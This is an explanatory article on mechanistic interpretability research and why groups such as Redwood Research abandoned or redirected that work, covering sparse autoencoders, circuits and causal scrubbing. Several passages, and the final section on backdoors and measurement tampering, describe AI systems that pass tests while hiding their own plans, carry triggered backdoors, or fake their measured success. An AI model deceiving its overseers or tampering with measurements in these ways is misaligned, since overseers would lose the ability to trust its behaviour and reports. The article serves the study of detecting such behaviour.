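# Research groups that abandoned or redirected their work on neural network interpretability

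## What interpretability groups set out to do

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. A neural network consists of layers of simple units (neurons) and adjustable numbers (weights) that set how strongly each neuron affects those in the next layer. Engineers design a training process that adjusts the weights using a vast number of examples, but they almost never know how the finished network arrives at its outputs. Several research groups have tried to find out, mostly because they worry about what more powerful AI systems might do. Since 2022, some of those groups have stopped, and others have changed their goal or lost the people who did the work.

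The field has never quite settled what counts as success in interpretability, which makes these groups hard to judge. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and many other institutions, defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. This definition covers goals of very different difficulty, since predicting a network's behaviour on any input takes a nearly complete account of it, while catching one kind of bad answer may take very little understanding.

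### The aim in 2019

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) is an early statement of the larger ambition. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time and later moved to Anthropic, replied under the post that Hubinger's description of his views was "pretty accurate".

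A compiler turns human-readable code into machine instructions, and Olah pictured a similar process in reverse that would turn a trained network into human-readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But it would be faithful to the network, and Olah thought people could produce it if they were willing to inspect every neuron. When a commenter asked what "faithful" meant, Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, gave a working definition: the readable version should be able to replace the original network with no effect on its final accuracy. He said the team did not want approximations. Ambitious reverse-engineering is the pursuit of this kind of near-complete, human-understandable account of how a network works.

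Olah ranked auditing first among the uses of interpretability. Developers would check what an AI system had learned before releasing it, and if they found something dangerous, they could discard the system and try again. His team measured its progress with a game. One researcher altered a network, for instance so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a second researcher had to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Olah also hoped that engineers would design networks deliberately instead of by trial and error, and that they could train a network on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself. His most speculative idea was to use networks as microscopes. People would study what a network had learned about the world without ever letting it act there.

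Safety researchers wanted auditing particularly because a system might behave well whenever people test it and still have plans of its own. Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, struggle to rule this out, because a system that recognises a test can pass it. But Hubinger argued that auditing would help as long as the AI was not actively trying to deceive the tools, so the 2019 version of his argument was strongest for ordinary mistakes in what a network had learned.

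In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. They thought a promising route was to list every feature the model represents. With a complete list, researchers could begin to argue that certain kinds of mechanism do not exist in the model. An incomplete list would not support that argument, since the missing features could be the ones involved in deception. Completeness therefore mattered a great deal to groups whose main fear was deception, and they could see a shortfall as failure where an engineer might consider it minor.

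There were doubts early on. Olah guessed that networks would become easier to read as they approached human ability, then harder again some way beyond it as their concepts became alien to humans. His evidence was that better image classifiers seemed to have crisper concepts than weaker ones. Daniel Filan found this evidence weak in a later review under Hubinger's post. He also noted that the team's published work by then involved inspecting weights and neurons by hand, which he did not expect to scale.

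### Features, circuits and superposition

When a network processes an input, each neuron produces a number called its activation. A layer's activations form a list, or vector. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of those vectors, meaning a combination of neuron activations in fixed proportions. A circuit is a subset of the network's features, together with the weights that connect them, said to carry out a particular behaviour.

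In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the weights backwards from a neuron that detects cars in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They found that it combines features from earlier layers, responding to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part. This is a circuit, and researchers can identify it from the weights. They can also test whether they understand it by predicting what will change when they edit a weight.

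In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs, and no neuron detects only cars. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, meaning that a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so single neurons respond to unrelated things. This lets the network use fewer neurons, and a later layer can still recover the dog feature as long as dogs and cars do not appear together.

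A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions need not be exactly perpendicular. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. The drawback is interference, since each active feature looks a little like several others. Elhage and colleagues showed this tradeoff in networks small enough to check, by training one to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four. At 90 per cent, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

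Rare features seldom interfere because they are seldom active, and language is full of rare things. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people as little known as some of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). They said it was very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks.

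Superposition makes it hard to inspect a network neuron by neuron. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them in effect combines 25 connections that researchers must disentangle. The difficulty persists in newer models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists polysemanticity as "a pervasive challenge".

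The word "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, which is too broad, and as any property that humans understand, which excludes properties a network might discover before humans do. They settled for a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfying formal definition. A project to list *all* the features of a model therefore began without an agreed way to tell when the list was complete.

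### Sparse autoencoders

Anthropic's researchers tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues report that pushing networks towards fewer active neurons, in the extreme case only one at a time, eliminated superposition but left the neurons polysemantic. They explain why with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next word. The model's average prediction error (its loss) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours a neuron that fires for two.

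The remaining option was to find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training. Researchers did this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) uses a simple version, which works as follows.

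1. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ from the model and computes $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$. Here $M$ is a matrix and $b$ a vector, both learned, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $c$ is the strength of one dictionary item.
2. The dictionary is the set of rows of $M$. Each row is a direction of length 1, and there are usually more rows than the model has activations at that point.
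3. The decoder adds the items back together, each multiplied by its strength, to give a reconstruction $\hat{x} = M^{T}c$.
4. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make the loss $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert c\rVert_1$ small. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses.

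To see what the penalty is for, suppose that a model has two activations and stores three features in them, in directions 120 degrees apart: dog at (1, 0), car at (−0.5, 0.87) and boat at (−0.5, −0.87). A car of strength 2 gives the activations (−1, 1.73). The first activation alone can't distinguish it from a boat of strength 2, which also gives −1. If an SAE has those three directions as its dictionary and $b$ is zero, multiplying by $M$ gives −1 for dog, 2 for car and −1 for boat. ReLU sets the negatives to zero and leaves car at 2, and the decoder returns (−1, 1.73), with no error.

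But the three directions cancel when added in equal amounts, so "dog 1, car 3, boat 1" reconstructs the same activations just as well. The two descriptions differ in loss only because of the penalty. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the loss is 0.2 for the car alone and 0.5 for the mixture, so minimizing the loss selects the car alone.

The method also depends on features being rare. If a dog and a car appear in the same picture, each at strength 1, the activations become (0.5, 0.87). The encoder outputs half the true strength for each, the reconstruction is half as long as it should be, and the loss rises to 0.35, of which 0.25 is reconstruction error.

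Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons, trained on 8 billion samples of its activations and learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items. They focused on a dictionary with 4,096 items. Cunningham and colleagues automated the next step, working out what the items mean. A language model described each item from texts that activated it, then used the description to predict the item's activations on other texts. The item's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. An item for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. Another, which the language model described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so that description failed to predict the item's activations. In the early layers, dictionary items scored higher on average than single neurons and the older statistical methods, but this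 advantage had almost vanished by the final layer.

These encouraging results explain why so many groups took up SAEs, but they fell well short of reverse compilation. The loss uses sparsity as a proxy for meaning and for what the rest of the model does with the activations, and measures neither directly. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric they could use to judge whether an autoencoder was working, but had not found a satisfactory one. Goh's standard in 2019 had been no loss at all, but replacing a model's true activations with SAE reconstructions can greatly reduce its performance. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, in which this replacement cut performance by 10 per cent when the SAE had trained on data from the task at hand, and by 40 per cent when it had trained on the full range of text.

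Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the description. An SAE helps with the first step, but even a perfect dictionary would leave the other two to be done. Redwood Research built its own test for checking descriptions, called causal scrubbing, during its 2021 to 2022 experiments.

### Probes and steering vectors

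Two simpler tools are alternatives to SAEs. A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a chosen property. The researcher collects activations from examples with and without the property and fits a set of weights $w$ and a constant $k$, so that $w \cdot x + k$ is high when the property is present. In the toy model above, a car probe could use the car direction as $w$, which would give 2 for the car and −1 for a dog or a boat of the same strength. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

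A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They often get one by averaging the activations on texts that have some quality, such as politeness, and subtracting the average on texts that lack it. If adding the vector makes the model more polite, that is some evidence that the direction affects behaviour, though adding it may have other effects too.

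Researchers who use probes choose a concept and look for it in the network, whereas those who reverse engineer a network start from its parts and try to work out what they do. A probe for deception can therefore take few resources and be quite useful, but it will not reveal a danger that nobody thought to look for. Researchers have to measure whether sparse autoencoders outperform probes, the simplest competing method, by enough to justify the resources they require. This question weighed heavily in Google DeepMind's decision to put less work into sparse autoencoders.

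### How the groups changed course

Groups that fell short of the 2019 ambition responded in different ways. Redwood Research, a non-profit in California, stopped its interpretability programme. Google DeepMind kept its team but changed the goal to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means applying knowledge of model internals, or simpler tools, to concrete safety problems and judging the work by measured results. Conjecture, a London start-up, and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, moved to other work, while researchers who had done interpretability there continued it elsewhere.

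A group may stop working on interpretability because its experiments were disappointing or because it found something more urgent to do, so not every such decision is evidence against the method. When an organisation changes focus but its researchers continue the same work elsewhere, the people closest to the research have evidently not given up on it. OpenAI and Anthropic are useful comparisons because they met many of the same technical obstacles and continued, with different methods or intended uses.

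All six groups studied the insides of neural networks at least partly for safety reasons, and all left enough of a public record to compare their decisions with their results. Their conclusions were not independent, however, because people moved and collaborated between groups, and a disappointing result in one could easily lower expectations in another. Olah went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research co-wrote both Cunningham and colleagues' SAE paper and the 2025 review, the latter with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

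## Redwood Research's experiments, 2021 to 2022

In 2021, Redwood Research's main project was an attempt to build a classifier that people could not fool, even when they deliberately looked for inputs it would get wrong. Late that year, the staff decided the project had gone well enough to split Redwood's research in two, with one part continuing this work and the other taking up interpretability. The fullest public account of that choice is *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a long conversation recorded in 2025 between Buck Shlegeris, who helped to lead Redwood, and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined as a researcher around the time of the split.

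Anthropic had shown Redwood unpublished work by Olah and his colleagues on transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, another safety non-profit, was often in touch with Redwood. He thought interpretability was reasonable to try and suggested some first directions. Shlegeris also thought the work would suit him because he considered himself better than most safety researchers at inventing mathematical concepts and thinking up experiments. He now regrets that reasoning because he no longer believes mathematical inventiveness was the most important skill for the work.

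A transformer keeps a vector for every token in a text, and each layer in turn updates these vectors. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes a query vector from the current token, and a key vector and a value vector from every token so far. When a token's key matches the query well, the head attends to that token, which means it copies over the token's value. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a block of ordinary neurons that works on one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A token with a higher logit is more probable.

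Heads and MLPs all add their outputs to the same vectors. A researcher can therefore remove one component's output from the sum, or replace it with that component's output on a different text, and see how the prediction changes. Most of Redwood's published experiments use some form of this replacement.

### Indirect object identification

Shlegeris urged his colleagues to find "the biggest circuit ever". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to do so in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification.

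The researchers generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. They chose the task partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard any that appear twice and output the one that remains. This gave them a good idea of what to look for in the model.

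The researchers invented a method called path patching to find the attention heads responsible. They ran the model on a sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. Then they replaced one head's output on the original sentence with its output on the copy, but only along a chosen path through the network. They measured how much this reduced the gap between the logits of the two names in the original sentence. They started at the model's output and worked backwards.

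Three heads in late layers had a large direct effect. These heads, called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever they attend to. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens over 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. Four heads in earlier layers stop the name movers from attending to "John". They pass on which name appears twice and where it first appeared, and the position matters more than the name. They get this information from heads that detect the repetition.

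Oddly, two heads make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads reduce the model's confidence because training heavily penalises confident mistakes. When the researchers removed all the name movers at once, they found to their surprise that the logit gap fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had taken over the name movers' function, and the researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

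Redwood's researchers suspected that the network had developed backup components because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* later reported similar self-repair in large language models, where a later layer of attention heads appears to take over when researchers disable an earlier one. This makes a component's importance harder to judge, since removing it may do much less damage than its normal contribution would suggest.

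The finished circuit had 26 heads in seven groups. Wang and colleagues tested its faithfulness by removing every other head and comparing the result with the whole model. They removed a head by replacing its output with an average over sentences from the same template with unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but deletes the information about which name plays which role. The circuit's logit gap differed from the model's by 0.46, so they calculated that it achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. They never removed the MLPs, so the 87 per cent includes any contribution from them.

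A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, because a network may do the same job in two places. If researchers find only one of them, their circuit will perform well, but it will fail when they remove that part, while the full model carries on. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and checked whether

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

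stayed small, where $F$ is the average logit gap. It did when they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But when they used a search procedure to choose the heads that would make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, not far short of the model's entire logit gap.

The researchers also checked that each of the 26 heads was needed. For every head, they found some set of other heads that could be removed first, so that removing the head itself then changed the logit gap by at least 1 per cent of its original value. For some heads the change was little more than that.

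For comparison, the researchers built a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer. Its logit gap was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. Random removals showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, which favours the larger one. But the two did about equally badly on the hardest test, the search procedure, which gave little reason to think that the extra heads had completed the explanation.

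The circuit helped the researchers predict mistakes. If the model picks the name that appears only once, repeating that name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence about Mary having a good day before the one in which John hands over the milk, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time. With an extra sentence about John instead, it did so only 0.4 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit.

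The researchers did not know why the heads that suppress "John" attend where they do, or what the layer norms, which rescale the vectors between steps, contribute. The largest gap in their explanation was the MLPs. The model could still do the task when they removed any one MLP other than the first, but it failed when they removed all the MLPs after the first. They also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found some heads that directly affected the output but did not attend to either name, so their explanation might not hold even for a slightly larger model.

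The circuit became one of the field's standard examples, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it as a test case. It is familiar enough that GPT-5 described its main parts in an answer reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), although GPT-5 credited the discovery to Anthropic.

### How causal scrubbing works

Wang and colleagues had needed several tests to evaluate one circuit, and the tests gave different impressions of how good it was. Redwood wanted a procedure that would work on almost any explanation and summarise its quality in a single number. Its *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes the resulting method, which drew on the indirect object work and on conversations with Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu.

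Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by swapping activations that the explanation implies are interchangeable, either because they carry the same information or because they carry no relevant information. If the explanation is correct, these swaps should not hurt the network's performance. The method makes as many of them as it can at once and measures how much performance drops.

1. Draw the model as a graph. Each node is a computation, and the arrows show which computations feed into which.
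2. Draw the explanation as a smaller graph, whose nodes are quantities that a person can understand, and match each one to a node in the model. The explanation treats the rest of the model as unimportant.
3. Take an input from the dataset and start at the model's output. For each matched node that feeds into it, choose at random another input for which the explanation gives that node the same value. For the unmatched nodes that feed into it, choose any input at random.
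4. Work backwards in the same way from each substitute input until every path reaches the start of the network. A single run now combines activations from many different inputs.
5. Compute the output and measure its loss against the correct answer for the original input. Repeat this many times and take the average.

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues illustrate causal scrubbing with a small model that takes three numbers. According to the proposed explanation, node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second number, and node D checks whether either check succeeded, while node C and the third number are irrelevant.

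D outputs yes for the input (5, 6, 7), so the algorithm can substitute any other input for which D outputs yes, such as (8, 0, 4). It then works backwards from (8, 0, 4). A's activation can come from any input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 9), and B's from any input whose second number is not greater than 3, such as (2, 1, 5). C's activation can come from any input. Only the first number is supposed to matter within A, so the algorithm replaces the other two with numbers from another input. If the explanation is right, D should still output yes. If A also uses the third number, the output will often be wrong and the loss will rise.

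Redwood's researchers replaced activations with real ones from other inputs because they thought using zeros or averages could give misleading results. They gave the example of a network trained with dropout that normally relies on one module and has another as a spare. If researchers set the main module's output to zero, the spare takes over and the main module appears useless. If they instead replace that output with the module's output on a different input, the spare stays idle and performance falls, correctly showing that the network relies on the main module.

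To score an explanation, Redwood reported how much of the model's performance survived:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{baseline loss} - \text{scrubbed loss}}{\text{baseline loss} - \text{model loss}}$$

The baseline loss is the loss when the researchers assume that what they are explaining does not matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's own loss is 0.2, the baseline loss is 1.2 and the loss after scrubbing is 0.5. The score is (1.2 − 0.5) / (1.2 − 0.2), or 70 per cent. If the scrubbed loss were 1.3, the score would be −10 per cent. The score can also exceed 100 per cent, so it is not really a proportion, and Redwood's researchers described it as an aid for comparing losses.

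An incorrect explanation can still score well if the property it names nearly always occurs with the right one, and a vague explanation can score well because it permits few swaps. Redwood proposed letting an adversary add detail to an explanation wherever this would lower its score the most. The method can also be very slow, since it visits a node once for every path between that node and the output.

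Researchers at Stanford had been working on a similar idea, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops into a general theory. Both approaches swap activations, but causal scrubbing compares the model's outputs only with one another, not with the output that the explanation itself would give.

### The bracket checker

Redwood first tried the method on a tiny transformer that its researchers had already analysed by hand. The model had three layers with two attention heads each, and its only task was to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets was balanced. It was right on 99.99 per cent of random sequences.

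A sequence is balanced if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones and never closes a bracket that it has not opened. The sequence "())(" meets the first condition but not the second. According to Redwood, two heads detected whether the counts matched, and one head in the last layer detected whether any bracket was closed without having been opened.

This explanation scored 88 per cent. The counting heads also seemed to check whether the sequence began with an opening bracket, and adding this check to the explanation raised the score to 93 per cent. The first score did not indicate that a check was missing.

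The researchers then gave more detailed accounts of where the heads got their information. The one for the counting heads lowered the score to 88 per cent. The one for the nesting head lowered it to 77 per cent, and it recovered to 84 per cent when they adjusted their description of what the head computes. With both detailed accounts together, the score was 72 per cent. More specific explanations permit more swaps, so some drop is normal, but a correct explanation would not have lost this much.

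In one respect, even 72 per cent makes the explanation look better than it was. The loss after scrubbing was 1.22. About 26 per cent of the sequences were balanced, so a program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26 per cent chance of balance would have had a loss of only 0.573, or about 87 per cent on Redwood's scale.

This happened because the baseline was extremely poor. Redwood obtained it by shuffling the correct labels, so a very confident model was often confidently wrong, giving a loss of 4.30. Redwood's researchers themselves pointed out the comparison with a constant guess. They still thought the explanation meaningful, because the scrubbed model keeps the original's confidence and each error therefore adds heavily to its loss. The scrubbed model classified 82 per cent of the sequences correctly, compared with about 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced".

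### Induction heads

Anthropic's researchers had described induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen. If a text mentions "Dursley" and later reaches "Durs", an induction head helps the model predict "ley". Many researchers regarded induction heads as one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models, which made them a fairer test of the method than a network that only checked brackets.

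In the standard account, a head in an early layer attends to the previous token, so the vector for "ley" records that "urs" came before it. When "urs" appears again, an induction head in a later layer attends to "ley", because it followed "urs" earlier, and copies it to the output. The induction head's query should therefore depend only on the current token, its key only on the previous-token head, and its value only on the token it copies.

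*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account in a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. The researchers used web text and kept only the predictions after tokens for which induction tends to help. The model's loss on these was 0.160. When they gave the induction heads an unrelated text and left the rest of the model alone, the loss rose to 0.213, which they used as the baseline. The scores measure how much of the 0.053 difference each explanation recovers.

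| Explanation | Query only | Key only | Value only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The query and key also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Several first-layer heads run without any swaps | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
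| For the query, three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account looked adequate for the value, much less so for the query, and poor overall. With 35 per cent of the loss recovered, the scrubbed loss is about 0.194, closer to the baseline's loss than to the model's. The first refinement helped because first-layer heads often attend to the current token and change its vector predictably, and the induction heads use this change. Looking at three tokens helped because a longer match is better evidence that a pattern will repeat.

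The researchers reached 91 per cent by leaving several heads untouched, so this version of the explanation did not cover what those heads do. They noticed that three of them attend almost entirely to copies of the current token wherever it appears in the text. Since these heads are in the first layer, a copy gives them the same information as the current token does. Adding this to the explanation lowered the score by five points but made the claim more definite. The researchers still did not consider the final version fully specific or fully understandable to humans.

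It is unclear how much the 35 per cent result weakened the original account. Before revealing it, Redwood's researchers asked some of the researchers who wrote Anthropic's paper on induction heads to guess the figure. Their guesses were roughly right, so they had apparently never believed that the simple explanation was complete. Someone who had only read about induction heads could easily have thought it was, and Greenblatt recalls that he and his colleagues had thought published explanations were better established than they were.

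### What the scores mean

The bracket checker's 72 per cent and the 86 per cent for induction heads are not comparable, so they are not evidence that Redwood understood induction better. The researchers set the bracket baseline by scrambling the whole model's answers, but for induction they disabled only two heads in a model that otherwise worked normally. A modest amount of damage therefore lowers the induction score by far more points than the bracket score.

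A few months later, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing wrote in a comment on Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores that explanations received. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95 per cent as basically correct. The scores the researchers had seen were much lower. He considered those explanations partially correct, but did not know whether they were good enough for making AI systems safe or whether the missing parts made them useless for that purpose.

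His uncertainty seems right, because whether a partial explanation is useful depends on its intended use. Wang and colleagues could predict how to confuse GPT-2 small without understanding its MLPs, but ruling out deception would take a much more complete explanation. The same researcher proposed judging explanations by whether they help people do something else, such as construct inputs that make the model fail. He would use the causal scrubbing score only to guide the search for better explanations.

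Variengien also applied causal scrubbing to the indirect object circuit he had helped find. In one experiment, he tested the claim as published by leaving every MLP in place and scrubbing the attention heads outside the circuit. Shlegeris later called the results for this circuit "mediocre". He said that low scores in general were part of the reason Redwood stopped its interpretability research.

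Most other researchers did not take up the method. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) found that most interpretability studies still used ad hoc evaluations, which made it difficult to measure progress or compare techniques. Some people continued to test published circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that, for two of the circuits it examines, removing 20 per cent of the connections barely affected how well the circuit approximated the model. Those circuits contained unnecessary parts, whereas Redwood was mainly concerned about missing parts.

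### "Is" or "was"

The behaviours in these experiments were all fairly easy to study. Anyone can write down a procedure for checking brackets or for picking the name that appears once, and induction has a simple pattern. Greenblatt wanted to know how a language model produces a behaviour that wasn't chosen for its simplicity, so he studied how small models predict whether the next word is "is" or "was".

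Most of this research is unpublished. This account is based on what Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled roughly three years later, and there is no paper with data, scores or code to check it against. Greenblatt said he had forgotten many of the details.

Greenblatt chose "is" and "was" because both words are common and the choice between them accounts for a relatively large part of a language model's loss. Many clues in a text also bear on the choice, such as other verbs, dates and the kind of document. He thought that other researchers picked behaviours that were easy to study and divided up models in ways that tended to highlight whichever parts were easy to understand.

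His models had two to four layers. He rewrote each one as a sum of terms of increasing complexity. In outline, for a text with words $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the model's preference for "is" over "was" becomes

$$\sum_i f_1(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_2(x_i, x_j) + \sum_{i,j,k} f_3(x_i, x_j, x_k) + \ldots$$

The first-order terms give the effect of each word on its own. The second-order terms adjust for each pair of words, and the third-order terms adjust again for each group of three. In an invented example, "yesterday" might make the model more likely to predict "was", and a second-order term might correct that effect when "yesterday" follows "until". If the first few terms covered most of the model's behaviour and a person could describe them briefly, that description would explain something that matters to the model's output.

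The number of terms grows very quickly. A text of 100 words has 100 single words, 10,000 ordered pairs, and 10 billion ordered groups of five. Greenblatt spent much of his time on code that could handle the higher-order terms with a manageable amount of computation. He got further with models he built from polynomials, which are easier to expand than the architectures then in common use. He also read an enormous amount of random web text to work out what the terms were responding to.

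He found many small heuristics. The model might add up evidence from individual words, give a word slightly more attention if it had a capital letter, subtract a correction for certain pairs, and then adjust that correction. In some places an MLP computed something with no obvious description. He could list many of these effects, but he saw no clear way to list them all, and no way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

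This could be due to the language models themselves or to how Greenblatt divided them into parts. A different decomposition might have produced fewer and more meaningful parts. He admits it wasn't obvious that he was working at the right level of abstraction, though he did not think the alternatives at the time were clearly better. He also cautions that his models were tiny. He believes larger models are easier to understand in some ways, but mostly are not.

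The study left him thinking that researchers often fail to ask what fraction of an effect their explanation covers. In another example with invented numbers, a model's logit for "is" is 2 higher than its logit for "was", and removing one head reduces the gap to 1.8. The experiment shows that the head contributes to the choice, but a researcher who claimed that this head is how the model chooses would be wrong about 90 per cent of the gap. The other 1.8 could come from a single, more important mechanism or from hundreds of tiny ones, and the experiment doesn't show which.

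Wang and colleagues reported what fraction of the model's performance their circuit explained. The fraction was high, but the task had a simple solution and they left the MLPs in place. There was no such simple solution to find in Greenblatt's models. Shlegeris recalls that he and his colleagues sincerely thought they might be able to explain how a small model chooses between "is" and "was", and were annoyed when they could not.

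## Why Redwood Research stopped, and how others responded

Redwood's leaders lost confidence in interpretability over several months. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say they mostly changed their minds in late 2022, about a year after the work began. By then they had the low causal scrubbing scores, and Greenblatt had failed to explain how small models choose between "is" and "was". That winter Redwood ran a bootcamp in mechanistic interpretability, for which it took on 30 to 50 junior people. Greenblatt says he and Shlegeris had become much more pessimistic before it started.

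Shlegeris remembers wondering, during the bootcamp's week-long break in about December, whether mechanistic interpretability made sense and deserved so much of Redwood's effort. The longer he thought about what it means to understand a model, the more sceptical he became.

### The reasons for stopping

The low scores shook Greenblatt and Shlegeris. Some papers had specific flaws, and Greenblatt says the two felt "gaslit somewhat by the literature", which had implied that researchers understood more than they did. He concedes that he and Shlegeris may have read it carelessly. This was a good reason to distrust published explanations, but a weaker reason to leave the field, since a group that finds the standards too low can try to raise them, as Redwood had with causal scrubbing.

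Redwood had also made little progress of its own. Greenblatt did not feel that the group was pushing the state of the art forward, and he did not think the state of the art was very advanced.

Doubts about the usefulness of interpretability probably did most to shape Redwood's next projects. Shlegeris began asking which problems people could not solve without looking inside a model. For almost any specific problem, he and Greenblatt could think of an easier solution. Even where a model's internals seemed to help, the sensible first project rarely involved an explanation that a human could understand. Greenblatt has since noticed the same thing in Anthropic's auditing games, in which researchers try to discover what is wrong with a model. The researchers have succeeded by spotting individual active features, and he suspects that weak, quickly built tools would have worked just as well.

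This objection would apply even if the scores had been high, because nobody needs an explanation that recovers 95 per cent of a model's performance if a linear probe can do the same job. But the objection is weaker when the goal is to rule out deception altogether, which no probe can do.

Other groups knew their explanations were incomplete but carried on. Shlegeris thinks the difference was partly temperament. He and Greenblatt tend to enter a field with a definite goal and complain when they miss it, whereas he thinks Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wants to write papers that show something good happening. Shlegeris doesn't really object to that, and he now believes interpretability is worth doing for reasons other than the original ones, but he wants people to notice when the goal has changed. As an example, Greenblatt cites Hubinger's 2019 post on Olah's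 views, which described the hope of turning entire models into readable code. Greenblatt wonders whether the field has given up on that.

### Backdoors and measurement tampering

Redwood spent the first half of 2023 looking for problems where methods that use a model's internals would beat black-box methods. The researchers asked what properties might make black-box methods fail on future systems, then tried to build test settings with those properties. Shlegeris considers this a step in the right direction, but he regrets how strange and abstract the settings became. He would now pick problems where internals seemed likely to help for any reason, without requiring that black-box methods be nearly hopeless.

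In one project, Redwood wanted to detect backdoors being triggered while a model was running. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The researchers started with complicated methods, some based on ideas from causal scrubbing, and were slow to find out that simple baselines did better. Greenblatt adds that existing research on backdoors was surprisingly bad, which made the project harder.

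He and Shlegeris give no figures, so the size of the gap is unknown. Still, the sophisticated methods did worse on a more practical test than most of Redwood's earlier ones, since it compared methods on a job that someone might want done. In 2022 the researchers had mainly measured how closely an explanation matched a model.

The other project was a benchmark for detecting measurement tampering. If people judge an AI's work by sensors or automatic checks, the AI could do the work properly, or it could interfere with the measurements so that they look right anyway. A detector has to tell real success from faked success when every measurement looks good. Black-box methods may struggle with this, but the model's activations might differ between the two cases.

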